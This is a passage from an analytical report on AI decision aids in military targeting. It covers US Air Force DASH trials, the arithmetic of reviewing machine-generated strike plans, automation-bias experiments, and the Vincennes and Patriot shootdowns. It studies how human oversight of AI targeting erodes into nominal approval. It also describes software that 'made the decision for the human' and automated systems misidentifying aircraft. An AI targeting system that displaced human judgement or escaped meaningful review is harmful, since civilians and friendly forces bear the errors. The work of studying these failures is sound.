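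Campaigners reply that widespread use makes rules more urgent. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, whom Løvold quotes, objected in November that armed forces were already using AI "in the targeting cycle" while governments delayed. A requirement to check targets would let armed forces keep the software, including its ability to find safer options. But it would slow them down, and a government that expects its enemy to skip the check has little reason to accept the delay alone.

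## Does machine speed push people out of the decision?

How much a human check slows an attack depends on how many plans the software produces and how many people are available to review them. The US Air Force has published impressive figures on the number of plans, but almost nothing on how well people review them.

### The DASH experiments

The figures come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas. Companies and a military team write software for specific decisions from the Air Force's list of 52, and battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without the software. The scenarios are unclassified so that companies and allies can take part.

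The first trial, in April 2025, covered what action to take on an object of interest. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes American and Canadian staff working through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with AI. The Air Force reported that the staff decided seven times as fast with AI and found three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made about as many errors as people. But the staff had practised on the first scenario, which may account for some of the improvement.

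The DASH-2 wargame in July 2025 was about matching weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes 45-minute simulations in which software gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking.

Major General Robert Claude, of the team that runs DASH, said that staff working by hand made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools made ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 320 seconds per plan for people and 0.8 seconds for the software, a 400-fold difference. Colonel Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times as fast. The two officers were evidently measuring different things, but the published accounts don't explain the gap.

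Some of the machine-made plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

Ohlund put the software's error rate at about the same as people's, but the tools generated 30 times as many options as people alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer would therefore have far more errors to find. If 10 per cent of solutions were bad, the roughly 6,000 that one vendor's tool produced in an hour would include about 600 bad ones, compared with 20 among a human team's 200.

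In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, people and software tools produced full courses of action, including supporting tasks such as refuelling and jamming. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations best, but they also had to plan for other kinds of forces, using about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the data and reworked the written guidance so that its software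 could use them. The 48 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do on familiar work. The 97 per cent comes from the best of several tools, with no published average for the rest.

The DASH-3 simulation also did not fully include weather, which had caused the known error in DASH-2. Organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand, so the 97 per cent figure may be weak evidence that the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

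### Who judged the plans?

The Air Force judged whether the DASH-3 plans were viable. The published accounts don't identify the assessors, give their detailed criteria or state whether the assessors knew which plans came from machines. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, DASH's host unit analyses the results after each trial and passes them to the sponsoring team. An organisation can learn a lot from testing its own ideas, but the results need independent confirmation.

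"Viable" is also a limited standard. A plan can be workable and tactically sound even if the target is a lorry carrying a crane.

The earlier comparison of consent and veto depended on the share of plans that are bad, the share that officers review in time, and the share of bad plans that they recognise. DASH's published results give some idea of the first but don't include the other two. In its requests for DASH-2 and DASH-3 tools, as reproduced on BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it planned to measure missed opportunities, speed, the accuracy of the human-machine team as a whole, and the operator's confidence in the solution.

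A team's accuracy doesn't show whether its human members contributed anything. Suppose about 95 per cent of the plans a team approves are valid. The software may have proposed plans that were already 95 per cent valid, and the officers approved them all, so their review made no difference. Or it may have proposed 100 plans, 30 of them bad, and the officers improved the result by rejecting 26 of the 30. The Air Force may be able to tell these cases apart, because its human-performance researchers collected data on the operators in DASH-2, but it has not published enough for anyone else to do so.

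Later rounds have not filled the gap. When the Air Force tested its tools together in May 2026, it asked operators to look for faults and report them to the developers. This is a good way to improve software, but people looking for faults probably review more critically than a busy crew would. The data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported on the event.

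A photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows that another round of experiments followed in July 2026. Henley's article of the same title describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems should be a better test of judgement, but Henley gives no figures for viability or for errors that people caught.

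The officers in charge say people will always make the final decision, but they also want machines to do more of the work leading up to it. At a forerunner of DASH in September 2024, some teams wrote software that "made the decision for the human". Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team, called this "a big deal" and welcomed it as a step towards a machine teammate, according to JBSA News' *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024).

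### The arithmetic of review

A force that has to decide on 1,000 targets in 24 hours faces a new one every 86 seconds on average. US forces reportedly reached about that pace in Iran in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, see that campaign as proof that AI is now central to American warfare. If each review takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets require 167 person-hours, or about seven reviewers working for 24 hours without a break.

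In practice, seven reviewers are not enough, because plans arrive unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do for ten minutes can't save that time for later, so the next burst of plans still creates a queue. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for one reviewer, if plans arrive at random and reviews vary in length:

average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With ten-minute reviews, the waits are:

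| Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

A team that shares one queue copes better, but its waits also grow sharply as it approaches full use. On the same assumptions, if 1,000 plans a day kept arriving, the average wait would eventually reach almost three hours with seven reviewers. With eight it would be about six minutes, and with nine under two.

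Keeping nine reviewers on duty around the clock takes 27 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day, so a shortage of staff is a weak excuse for skipping review. It is a better excuse for small headquarters, or for forces that lack people with the right training. But if 100 plans arrived together, nine reviewers would need almost two hours to clear them, and many mobile targets would have moved by then.

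Extra staff also don't help if the rules require one particular commander to approve every attack. Unless that commander delegates some approvals, they still have 86 seconds per target, even if they never sleep.

At ten minutes each, reviewing the 6,000 solutions in an hour's output from one DASH-2 vendor would take 1,000 person-hours. Nobody needs to review them all, because a force will carry out only one or two solutions to each problem, but people then have to rely on the software's ranking to exclude most of the rest.

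### Ways to shorten the queue

Besides adding staff, a force can shorten the reviews, and one sensible way is to match the time spent on each target to the risk. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are tanks in open country that need two minutes each, and 200 are buildings in towns that need 30 minutes each, the total is 127 person-hours. That is less work than before, even though the difficult cases get three times as long.

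Cutting review time for every plan is much riskier. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 1,000 plans in under six hours, but an officer needs about a minute to notice the crane on the lorry. Pressure may also make reviews worse even if they aren't shortened. Hartzler, a researcher at the defence contractor CAE USA, describes an experiment on trust in which participants did significantly worse on the task when their workload was heavier.

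Officers can also approve plans in batches. Spending ten minutes on each batch of 20 would cut the work to about eight hours but leave only 30 seconds per plan. This can work well when the plans depend on the same facts, such as plans to strike 20 aircraft shelters on one airfield, but it works badly for unrelated targets. If 5 per cent of plans are bad, about 64 per cent of the batches will contain at least one bad plan (1 − 0.95²⁰). Officers who can only accept or reject a whole batch would often have to give up 19 good plans to stop one bad one, so they would be strongly tempted to let it through.

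Switching from consent to veto stops the review backlog from delaying attacks, but it doesn't give anyone more time to review them. The commander may not notice the backlog, because attacks continue on schedule.

Mark Draper, a research psychologist, says in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) that designers often automate as much as they can and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. When something goes wrong, a person who hasn't been following events has to step in with little time to understand them. Draper would prefer designers to plan the work of people and machines together from the start.

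Some of the review can happen before the fight. A bridge or a fixed radar site won't move, so a staff can spend days checking it and leave only a short final check for changes, such as a new refugee camp nearby. If the staff had vetted 700 of the 1,000 targets beforehand and each of those needed only two more minutes, the day's review would fall from 167 person-hours to 73.

The commander can save more time by authorising a whole class of targets in advance, as with the standing permission to attack launchers until noon. The commander can also exclude the area around a hospital and limit the number of attacks, but neither precaution protects a crane lorry that drives into the permitted square before noon and is mistaken for a launcher.

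The remaining option is to slow the rate at which the software sends plans to people. If it released 42 plans an hour, nine reviewers would be busy for just under 80 per cent of the time. The software could keep calculating and update the plans that nobody had opened yet. Some targets would escape, so the commander would have to decide which kinds of target should go to the front of the queue.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes planning software that could work in a similar way. It continuously searches for better plans, so it could show its evaluations one after another. The paper leaves some questions for later research, including how the system and the decision-maker should interact.

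### Why air defence is different

Navies have used automatic engagement under human supervision for decades. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Its crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate. In broad terms, it has four modes:

- Manual: operators choose the target and direct the engagement themselves.
- Semi-automatic: the system works out how to hit the target, and an operator decides whether to fire.
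- Automatic preparation: the system does more of the work, but an operator must still act before it fires.
- Fully automatic: the system fires at anything that meets criteria the crew has set, such as speed, height and direction, unless someone stops it.

The first three are consent arrangements and the fourth is a veto arrangement. On land, the Patriot system's auto-fire mode and some guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells also use a veto arrangement.

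The case for automatic fire is strongest when there is very little time. If a missile flying just above the sea appears over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship, it arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 30 seconds at 900. If eight arrive together, a crew approving each shot separately would have only a few seconds for each, even before allowing for the time the ship's own missiles need to reach them.

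Missile defence also suits automation because the target is unusually easy to describe. Few civilian objects fly low and very fast towards a warship, so a rule based on speed, height and direction excludes most of them. Apart from the ship's crew, there may be hardly anyone nearby for an interceptor to hurt. The crew can switch to automatic fire when an attack begins and back when it ends. Even so, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, after its crew decided to fire, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

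Attacks on land targets rarely have these advantages. A launcher can look like a lorry with a crane, and its speed and direction don't distinguish it from other traffic. It may be parked beside a block of flats, where the number of people at risk changes from minute to minute. An attacker who waits usually loses an opportunity, whereas a ship's crew who wait may be killed. Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review, but not their use to attack the launcher.

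The distinction is harder to apply when the launcher is about to fire. Destroying it may save as many lives as intercepting its missile, and the time available may be almost as short. But the force still has to identify the launcher and the people around it, and may be able to intercept the missile if the launcher fires first.

### The argument that the slower side loses

Supporters of faster decision-making argue that the side that decides first gains a growing advantage, because it acts on fresh information while the enemy responds to a situation that has already changed. Breaking Defense compares this to a runner lapping slower competitors. Henley, describing the May 2026 experiment, writes that American forces must decide faster than any adversary. If one side drops human review to gain time, the other may feel it has to do the same.

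The argument is convincing for artillery duels. Suppose two batteries can each locate the other from its first shot, and each needs six minutes to move. A battery that takes ten minutes to approve its reply will hit empty ground, while one that replies in four may destroy its opponent. Over a week, the slower side could lose most of its guns.

However, a force can gain a lot of speed without shortening review. Take the bomb from the launcher example, which needs 11 minutes to arrive, and the planning times from DASH-2:

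| | Planning | Review | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Software, full review | 8 seconds | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | About 21 minutes |
| Software, hurried review | 8 seconds | 20 seconds | 11 minutes | About 11.5 minutes |

If the launcher stays put for half an hour, staff working without the software are too late, but the software is fast enough even with a full review. If the launcher stays for only 15 minutes, the bomb will arrive in time only if the review is hurried. The missile takes four minutes, so it could still arrive in time after a full review, but with six times the expected civilian harm. The commander then has to choose between less checking, a weapon more dangerous to civilians, and letting the launcher go.

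Many strikes don't involve such a choice because their targets, such as bridges, depots, runways and headquarters buildings, usually stay where they are. These targets may matter most when a force hits them together, before the enemy can repair them or launch aircraft. That is a good reason to strike quickly, but a force that has known about the targets for months can finish most of the checking before the strikes begin.

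Colonel Zall makes another reply in Breaking Defense's account of the first trial, saying that software can save time in planning and leave people more time for judgement. A little evidence suggests that planning aids at least don't discourage thought. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an Army experiment with two teams of eight officers, one planning by hand and the other with software. The experimenters found no sign that the software encouraged planning by formula, and thought it might encourage creativity by letting planners explore more options. With only one team using each method, the experiment can't rule out much.

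The evidence from an event in Las Vegas in May 2026 is less encouraging. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, told the Air Force that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour by hand, and that with the software they finished five or six in about the same time, or roughly one every 10 to 12 minutes. The team could have spent almost half an hour on each of two tasks, but by his account they used the saved time to do more tasks. This is only one account, and the event was meant to speed up attacks, but it suggests that commanders who want the saved time spent on judgement will have to order it, perhaps by setting a minimum review time or limiting the number of tasks.

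The errors that come with speed can also outweigh the extra successes. Suppose a careful force makes 20 attacks a day, of which one is bad, while a hurried force makes 100, of which 20 are bad. The hurried force has 80 good attacks to the careful force's 19. But if a bad attack sets a force back by more than about 3.2 good ones help it, the hurried force ends the day worse off than the careful one. An attack on a decoy may only waste a missile, whereas one that kills friendly troops or brings another country into the war could do far more harm than three successes can offset. The law also judges each attack separately, so successful attacks can't make up for an unlawful one.

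The hurried force would also use up its weapons five times as fast. In a long war, the supply of missiles may limit the number of attacks well before the speed of planning does. A force with 40 long-range missiles left can't carry out 100 approved plans, and it could use some of the time the software saves to decide which 40 targets are worth hitting.

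## Do people check what the software proposes?

People catch some of the software's mistakes, and their success depends heavily on whether they can check its answer themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that West Point cadets who could compare an AI's answer with a picture followed its wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), students and online volunteers had nothing to check a robot's answers against, and they gave way to it in 58 to 67 per cent of disagreements, although it disagreed with them at random. There seems to be no comparable public figure for serving officers who review real attack plans.

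### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving an attack on the crane lorry because the software has labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose a clinic opened last week next to a real launcher, but the software's list of protected sites is a month old. No warning appears, so the officer assumes the target is cleared for attack.

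People also reject good advice because it comes from software, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. An officer who distrusts an unfamiliar plan might turn down the slower bomb in the launcher example and choose the missile, which endangers more civilians. Kahn and colleagues point out that reducing one of these tendencies doesn't automatically reduce the other.

The earlier comparison of consent and veto assumed that an officer recognises half of the bad plans. Automation bias lowers that share. Aversion to the software also leads officers to reject good plans, which the comparison left out.

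### Why people stop checking

The simplest reason people don't check is that checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Suppose each check takes a minute and the officer always recognises a bad plan. If 5 per cent of plans are bad, the officer finds one every 20 minutes on average. If 0.1 per cent are bad, each find takes nearly 17 hours of checking, and few people stay alert for that long. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

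Better software can bring a smaller gain than its error rate suggests if officers check its plans less carefully. For example, if 50 of 1,000 plans are bad and a wary officer stops 80 per cent of them, 10 bad attacks go ahead. If an upgrade cuts the bad plans to 10 but the officer relaxes and stops only 20 per cent of them, 8 go ahead. The upgrade has cut bad plans by 80 per cent but bad attacks by only 20 per cent.

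Workload also makes checking harder. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, warned in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has given them an answer, and that time pressure can make this worse. Her review drew mainly on aviation, so it offers little direct evidence about targeting. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she argued that full automation often suits rigid tasks with little chance of failure, and contrasted these with decisions in fast-changing conditions.

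Time pressure doesn't always make errors more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent. That rate was the same under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The AI also led the experts to correct 29 wrong judgements, so at this threshold its advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected.

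Advice can also shift a judgement without overturning it. In anchoring, the first figure or plan a person sees becomes the starting point for their own. An officer who would have estimated eight civilian casualties might settle on five after seeing the software's figure of three. A commander who sees the missile plan first may look for reasons to reject it rather than compare it with the bomb on equal terms.

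Finally, people may take less care when they can blame the software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes this as a concern of pessimists about military decision aids. The concern is plausible, but telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to address it. In simulated flights by airline-type pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect from making the pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who personally felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

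### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey in nine countries.

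The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The true gap may be wider, because wrong advice can't mislead people who have already made the same mistake, and the public got 52 per cent right in practice, against the cadets' 77 per cent. If both groups did about as well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned roughly 11 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice, and the public abandoned roughly 35 per cent.

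Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the paper describes a filter for disagreements. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

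The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment can't show that, because more of the cadets studied science or engineering, they took the test three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were also students identifying aircraft in a survey, not tired operations officers checking a queue of plans. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission.

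*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting by using a replica of a military targeting aid. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

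This is the best evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to targeting software. It counts against much of the legal and ethical writing on the subject, which Shereshevsky criticises for assuming that they do. But it compares how much soldiers trust two sources, not whether they can spot a mistake. A soldier could approve fewer of the software's strikes and still approve the one on the crane lorry. Reluctance to approve a strike with heavy collateral damage may also be sound caution rather than bias.

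Military advisers can be persuasive whether they are robots or humans. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answers, and the proportion was almost the same in each group. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

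The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets weren't making errors, and some might have changed their minds without any advice. But the trade-off resembles the one set by the weight on civilian harm in the launcher example. If a sentence of advice can change the minds of half a group of cadets about it, a commander's agreement with the software's ranking is weak evidence that the commander would have chosen the same weight.

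Senior officers seem cautious about trusting AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, under some human control and subject to international oversight. The survey measured what officers said they would trust, and they may not apply these conditions when they are tired.

### Experiments with students and the public

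In the classic experiment on automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students flying a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) gives the sample as 80 volunteers, half of them with the aid. The computer was very reliable, but when it failed to flag an event, the students using it responded about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for those without it. Some students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that their other instruments contradicted.

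The omission result matters most for kill webs because the recent experiments with cadets and soldiers don't replace it. A staff that stops searching the map for clinics because the software normally marks them could do worse than a staff with no software. But the students had little experience and nobody's life depended on their performance, so the 38-point gap is a poor estimate of the gap for a trained crew.

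Knowing a little about AI may be riskier than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The chance that people changed their answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The result fits the idea that beginners overestimate what they understand, but the differences are modest and a changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one.

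Holbrook and colleagues made the decision feel more serious. Their participants were briefly shown eight images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them was marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a random opinion and warned that it could be wrong. In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of disagreements with the robot, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

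The participants had only a fading memory to go on and never learned whether the robot had been right, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside the cadets' 8 per cent. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which made deferring to it reasonable. An officer who sees the ranked list without images is in much the same position. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do when they can't check than of whether they would check if they could.

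Motivation probably matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four of the others used experts on tasks from their own work. Officers reviewing strikes have expertise and a lot at stake, which is a reason to expect them to show less automation bias than the public, at least while they have time.

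### Doctors and language models

Language models are becoming part of targeting software, but the evidence on how people use their advice is better in medicine than in the armed forces. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In a later trial by the same group, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.

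A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who consulted the AI first with doctors who used it for a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither arrangement guaranteed better results than the AI alone. A human reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily make a strong model more accurate, and may overrule it when it is right. In targeting, this is a reason to choose reviewers' tasks carefully, because an officer may know things the model doesn't, such as that a unit moved an hour ago.

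### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had only minutes to decide.

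The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the mistake largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret what they saw as one. Aegis supplied the data, but people had to identify the aircraft, so Kahn and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

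The display gave altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The fighter code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment set to that area. That operator may have trusted a misleading reading, which would be a small error of commission. But the crew as a whole disregarded correct data, so the case is much better evidence of stress, expectation and poor display design than of automation bias.

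### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew of two. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to react, and fired.

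A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found several contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked communications that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic, and its crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had operated largely automatically in the war and that its operators had trained to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that favoured automated settings.

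Both cases fit the pattern of an error of commission, because the crews acted on wrong classifications. It is less clear that the crews were biased. The Tornado battery had a minute, no working signal from the aircraft and no wider picture, so even a sceptical crew would have had little basis for contradicting the software. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. The Patriot cases are strong evidence that an army trusted its system too much, but weaker evidence that the operators were biased.

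### Which remedies help people catch errors?

The most popular remedy is to have the software explain its proposals, but the results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises some studies in which explanations increased over-reliance and others in which they reduced it by making the AI's answer easy to verify. For the crane lorry, an explanation such as "long vehicle with raised arm, consistent with a launcher" might sound convincing but would give the officer nothing to test. Showing today's image beside last week's would let the officer see the crane.

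In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the software and trust in human analysts. The researchers also report that participants evaluated more thoughtfully, but greater willingness to approve the software's strikes is an improvement only if the strikes are sound. A medical study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, tested more directly whether people detect a model's errors. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model didn't significantly restore it.

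Confidence scores raise a similar problem. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so it changed how far cadets trusted the advice without helping them find errors. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as good calibration, which it would be if the label were informative. A confidence score of 95 per cent on the crane lorry would probably have the same effect as the label.

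Asking people to judge for themselves before they see the software's answer has better support. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which this and similar measures, such as a forced delay before the AI's answer appeared, reduced over-reliance on the AI. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a headquarters that asked its officers which design they preferred might choose a less effective one.

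People who judge first may still defer to the machine, however. Holbrook's participants also gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, and most still deferred when it disagreed. Judging first works best when the person has separate evidence and a disagreement triggers a second look. If an analyst has already written "lorry" and the software then proposes "launcher", the brigade has a reason to stop. A compulsory delay helps even less if the officer has no evidence to examine, because they can spend the time just looking at a score.

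In an experiment that compared two-person crews with people working alone, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) but not errors of omission (missing something the software didn't flag). It is harder to train people to notice a clinic that nobody has mentioned than to doubt a recommendation in front of them. A checklist that tells the officer to consult a separate map of protected sites might reduce omissions, though the experiment didn't test one. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users, but also warns that interfaces contribute to bias even among highly trained pilots.

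In the same experiment, crews of two missed unflagged problems and followed wrong directions as often as people working alone, so a second signature may add little protection. Two reviewers who each caught half of the bad plans independently would together catch three quarters. But two officers who look at the same screen see the same mistakes, and each may assume that the other has checked. A second reviewer would probably be more useful with a different source of information, such as a live video feed that the first reviewer doesn't have.

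### When does review become nominal approval?

Approval is nominal when the person who gives it, however conscientious, lacks the time, information or standing to decide otherwise. Automation bias is a different problem, in which an officer could have spotted the software's mistake but didn't look. Training may help a biased officer, but a nominal approver needs more time, a better screen or a superior who accepts refusals.

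Time is the easiest of these to measure, which is partly why disputed reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza drew so much attention. But an officer who has already spent an hour on the evidence may need only 20 seconds for a final check, and another could spend ten minutes on a plan without learning anything relevant to the target's identity.

Information can disappear well before a plan reaches the commander. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a CNN report that American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because of false intelligence in a report an analyst had produced with the help of AI. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating sees this as a textbook case of automation bias, but CNN's account doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI, so ordinary carelessness is also possible. Either way, a commander who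 saw only the finished report would have had little chance of noticing that its central claim was false.

An officer's standing to refuse a plan is harder to see. Suppose an officer can approve a plan in five seconds but must spend five minutes justifying each refusal to headquarters. With 40 plans an hour, the officer could refuse at most 11, even without spending any time reading them. No rule forbids a twelfth refusal, but the procedure leaves no time for it. A junior officer whose general has praised the software in public may feel able to refuse far fewer.

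A high refusal rate doesn't prove that review is real, because the refusals have to fall on the right plans. Take 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad:

| | Bad plans refused | Good plans refused | Plans approved | Share of approved plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who refuses 10% at random | 5 | 95 | 900 | 5% |
| Officer who examines the evidence | 30 | 19 | 951 | 2.1% |

The officer who refuses at random turns down twice as many plans and looks stricter, but the share of bad plans is the same among those approved as among those the software proposed. Review improves the result only when an officer is more likely to refuse a bad plan than a good one.

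Review can also become nominal gradually. A headquarters may introduce software while experienced analysts still examine the images, then move the analysts to other work after finding that they seldom disagree with it. An officer still approves each plan, but a few years later that officer may never have identified a launcher or planned a strike by hand, and so have little basis for doubting a plan. The Australian Army Research Centre relays the philosopher Shannon Vallor's related concern about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. An armed force that wants its officers to be able to refuse a plan may have to keep them practising the work the software has taken over.

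## What does the record of recent wars show?

Most of the public evidence on targeting software comes from the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023 and Ukraine's defence against Russia. In all three, software helped forces find targets faster than a staff could by hand, and officials maintain that people made the final decision to strike. Much less evidence exists on how software paired those targets with weapons.

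### Maven Smart System

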